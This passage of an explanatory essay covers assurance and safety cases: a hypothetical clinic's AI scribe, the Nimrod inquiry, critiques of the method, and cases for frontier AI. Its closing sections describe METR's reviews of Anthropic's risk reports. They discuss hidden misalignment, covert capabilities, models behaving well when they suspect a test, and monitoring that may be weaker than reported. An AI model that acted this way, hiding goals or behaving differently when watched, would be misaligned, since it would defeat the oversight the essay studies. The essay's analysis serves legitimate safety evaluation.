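| Clinicians add mistakes of their own when they edit a draft | Reviewers compare signed notes, and not only drafts, with the recordings |
| The vendor's supplier changed the language model without notice | The clinic runs 50 old recordings through the scribe every month and compares the notes |
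| Patients who refused to let the clinic keep recordings have more complicated visits | The clinic compares the two groups' diagnoses and numbers of prescriptions |

The fourth defeater is the most damaging because the calculation counts only errors that begin in a draft. It leaves out new errors that clinicians add while editing, such as typing the wrong unit when correcting a dose. Directly checking even 200 signed notes would show whether this happens often, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

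Some defeaters are impractical to resolve. If Millbrook sees too few patients with interpreters to test the AI system properly on those visits, it can exclude the visits from the claim and have clinicians write those notes themselves. This makes the claim narrower but more useful to the clinic, because the evidence supports it and people can check it.

### Where framework conformity belongs

Conformity with a framework can support the claim about monitoring. Checking notes this spring does not show that anyone will check them next spring, so Millbrook needs some evidence that the checks will continue. The Joint Commission's AI certificate, if the clinic's hospital network has one, provides some. The yearly audits behind a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate probably also make Millbrook more likely to hear about a new version. A full year of completed monthly checks would be better evidence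 than either certificate, but a new customer will not have that record yet.

Millbrook can remove the certificates from the case to see how much they contribute. It should then be a little less sure that the monitoring will last, but its estimate of the error rate stays the same because that estimate comes entirely from the 600 drafts.

In a bad version of the case, conformity is the only support:

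The claim in one assurance case is that at most 1 signed note in 200 at Millbrook Clinic contains a clinically serious error. The evidence given for it is that the vendor conforms to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

The case is missing a statement that connects its evidence to its claim, namely that when a vendor conforms to the NIST framework, at most 1 in 200 signed notes from its scribe at Millbrook will contain a clinically serious error. Hardly anyone would sign such a statement, because the framework contains no error limit, no study has linked conformity to error rates, and the vendor has never measured how many errors Millbrook's clinicians miss. The case is what Seth and Sankarapu call fragile, because its evidence is of the wrong kind.

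The vendor might reply that it has set its risk tolerance at 1 in 200, as the framework suggests, and has shown by testing that it stays within that limit. In that case the evidence is the vendor's test, so Millbrook should replace the framework with the test in its assurance case and then look for defeaters to the test.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the claims and arguments in AI safety cases, includes arguments that infer safety from conformity with recognised standards. These arguments can work when the standard itself sets the limit stated in the claim, as FIDO's does for fingerprint readers. Conformity would also be good evidence for the main claim if a standard allowed at most 1 serious error in 200 signed notes and required tests of scribes in clinics like Millbrook.

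### The Nimrod safety case

Organisations can also produce a long and expensive safety case that misses the danger. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the aircraft's safety case had gone wrong.

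The military had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The manufacturers left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

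The Haddon-Cave Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the extract in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, this assumption turned the safety case into "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". An AI scribe vendor with two years of satisfied customers could easily start with the same assumption about its product.

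An assurance case can become the kind of compliance paperwork it is meant to replace. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Many authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some wrote only to satisfy the rules. Auditors tended to examine how a case was produced rather than its content. He notes that a former railway inspector made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, saying that auditors "chase paper trails" and that whether the safety case was adequate was "seldom asked".

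He still calls safety cases "invaluable tools" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short and written by the organisation that runs the equipment, with a major role for the staff who operate and maintain it. In a clinic, those staff would be the clinicians who sign the notes and the nurse who checks them. They are likely to know, for example, that the scribe struggles when a patient's relative answers the questions.

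### The charge of confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave mostly blamed how people carried out the method, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a problem in the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read doubtful evidence in its favour, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She proposes starting from the harm instead and trying to show how the system could cause it, as engineers do in a hazard analysis.

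The Nimrod safety case supports Leveson's criticism. It started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and the Nimrod Review lists "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the faults of military safety cases in general. The criticism also applies to Millbrook, because a manager who has already signed the contract and promised the doctors an hour less typing a day will not look very hard for the fourth defeater.

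Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He cites two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. The new name did not catch on, and Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's defence ministry reviewed the idea and rejected it.

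Another response is to have someone other than the author challenge the case. Kelly warned that a case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing. This seems more promising, because a new title does not change what the author hopes to find. A table of defeaters helps only if the people filling it in would be pleased to discover a serious one. Millbrook could ask a pharmacist from another clinic to spend a day looking for flaws in its case, and judge the day by whether the pharmacist found any.

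Leveson's alternative is also compatible with an assurance case. The clinic can first ask how a note could harm a patient, then use the answers to decide which claims the case must include. Feakins and colleagues describe normal safety practice in this way, with the argument based on a hazard analysis.

### Do assurance cases improve safety?

No study appears to have compared accident rates for similar systems with and without assurance cases. Such a study would be hard to do because regulators usually impose the method on a whole industry at once and change other rules at the same time. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and suggested that health care should use them mainly to set out risks, rather than as a regulatory tool to show that safety is acceptable.

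The Nimrod may be the best argument from experience for assurance cases. The review concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The inquiry knew the aircraft's history in detail, but it made this judgement after the event and about only one aircraft.

Management-system certificates have a better record on safety than assurance cases, because no study of assurance cases is comparable to the injury study of OHSAS 18001. It is still unknown whether writing an assurance case makes a scribe safer. An assurance case is preferable as evidence about a scribe because a reader can see which number it depends on and check that number.

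### Stating how confident to be

A decision-maker who reads "the rate is at most 1 in 200" will want to know how sure the authors are. A simple method adds up the doubts. Suppose Millbrook is 90 percent confident in the calculated rate, 95 percent confident that it will keep using the tested version and 90 percent confident that the monitoring will work. The doubts are 10, 5 and 10 percent, so its confidence that everything holds is at least

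100 − (10 + 5 + 10) = 75 percent

Adding the doubts together doesn't require assuming that they are independent, so the sum is cautious. The calculation is simplified by treating the statistical confidence in the rate as a probability. The other two numbers are guesses, and the total leaves out any defeater nobody has thought of.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals in 2017 and found that they could produce implausible results and that there was little evidence that any of them were trustworthy. Most proponents had offered a single worked example in which the answer looked sensible. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on an argument that an AI model was incapable of helping with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the argument.

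Some engineers prefer to report how many defeaters have been answered, such as five of six. This count is easy to understand, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and encourages authors to list defeaters that are easy to answer. Millbrook would probably do best to give the measured rate with its range and then list the remaining doubts plainly. A clinic director can act on "we have not tested visits with interpreters" more easily than on "75 percent".

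### Cases for AI systems

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, offers a general structure for safety cases for AI systems, from narrow tools to the most advanced general models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical argument about the model with the social and ethical argument about the whole system. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering context and matching effort to risk.

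Millbrook's case is grounded and partly integrated, since it covers the clinicians as well as the software, but it is not balanced. It does not address whether patients with strong accents bear most of the errors, or who can listen to the recordings that the clinic now keeps for testing. An average error rate of 1 in 200 could hide a rate of 1 in 20 for one group of patients. The clinic would have to consider this if it used the BIG argument, though like the NIST framework, the BIG argument does not set an acceptable rate.

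Developers of the most capable models began to discuss safety cases around 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal, lists sixteen arguments that a developer could use and rates each on whether it is practical today, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three criteria, but monitoring was among the highest rated. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

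Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, think that much of this work uses the name without following the practice. Developers typically write the case when a model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, they point out, engineers justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, and a test such as firing birds at it is only one step. They want the case to begin before training and to continue until the developer retires the model. They also think a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it, and reject the suggestion that arguments from an organisation's culture matter mainly for weaker systems.

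Conformity matters more in an assurance case for an advanced model than in one for a medical scribe. Hidden goals are much harder to check for than wrong drugs in a scribe's notes, so the case depends more on whether the developer is careful and honest. An assessor would still need to see what the developer does, because a certificate is only partial evidence of it.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides are close in practice, since both would object to a polished argument assembled in the last week before release.

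### METR's challenge to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is close to a safety case for the company's models. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, is low. It bases this conclusion on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about.

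Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their alignment. It says each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". The four lines support this stronger conclusion only if they are sufficiently independent. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, an invented figure, four independent lines would raise confidence that a model is free of such misalignment from 50 percent to almost 99 percent. If one flaw could undermine all four, for example because misaligned models behave well whenever they suspect a test, confidence might rise only to about 75 percent. Anthropic acknowledges this potential defeater in the report's limitations, which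 include the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

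Anthropic keeps making its models more capable, so a case that depends mainly on limited capability gets weaker with every release, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime, while one that depends mainly on good safeguards can hold for the next model if the safeguards still work. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers would therefore have been too confident in the safeguards, and could not have found this defeater themselves.

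METR calls the review "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR reports that the process changed none of its conclusions. But if developers have a veto, the public may never learn of the most unfavourable reviews, much as employers in New York could decline to post an unfavourable bias audit.

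In May, METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction between a conclusion and its support when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Similarly, Millbrook's manager could be right that the scribe works well but defend that claim with a poorly designed survey of satisfied doctors.

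In November METR returned to the subject with much more access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact private information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.
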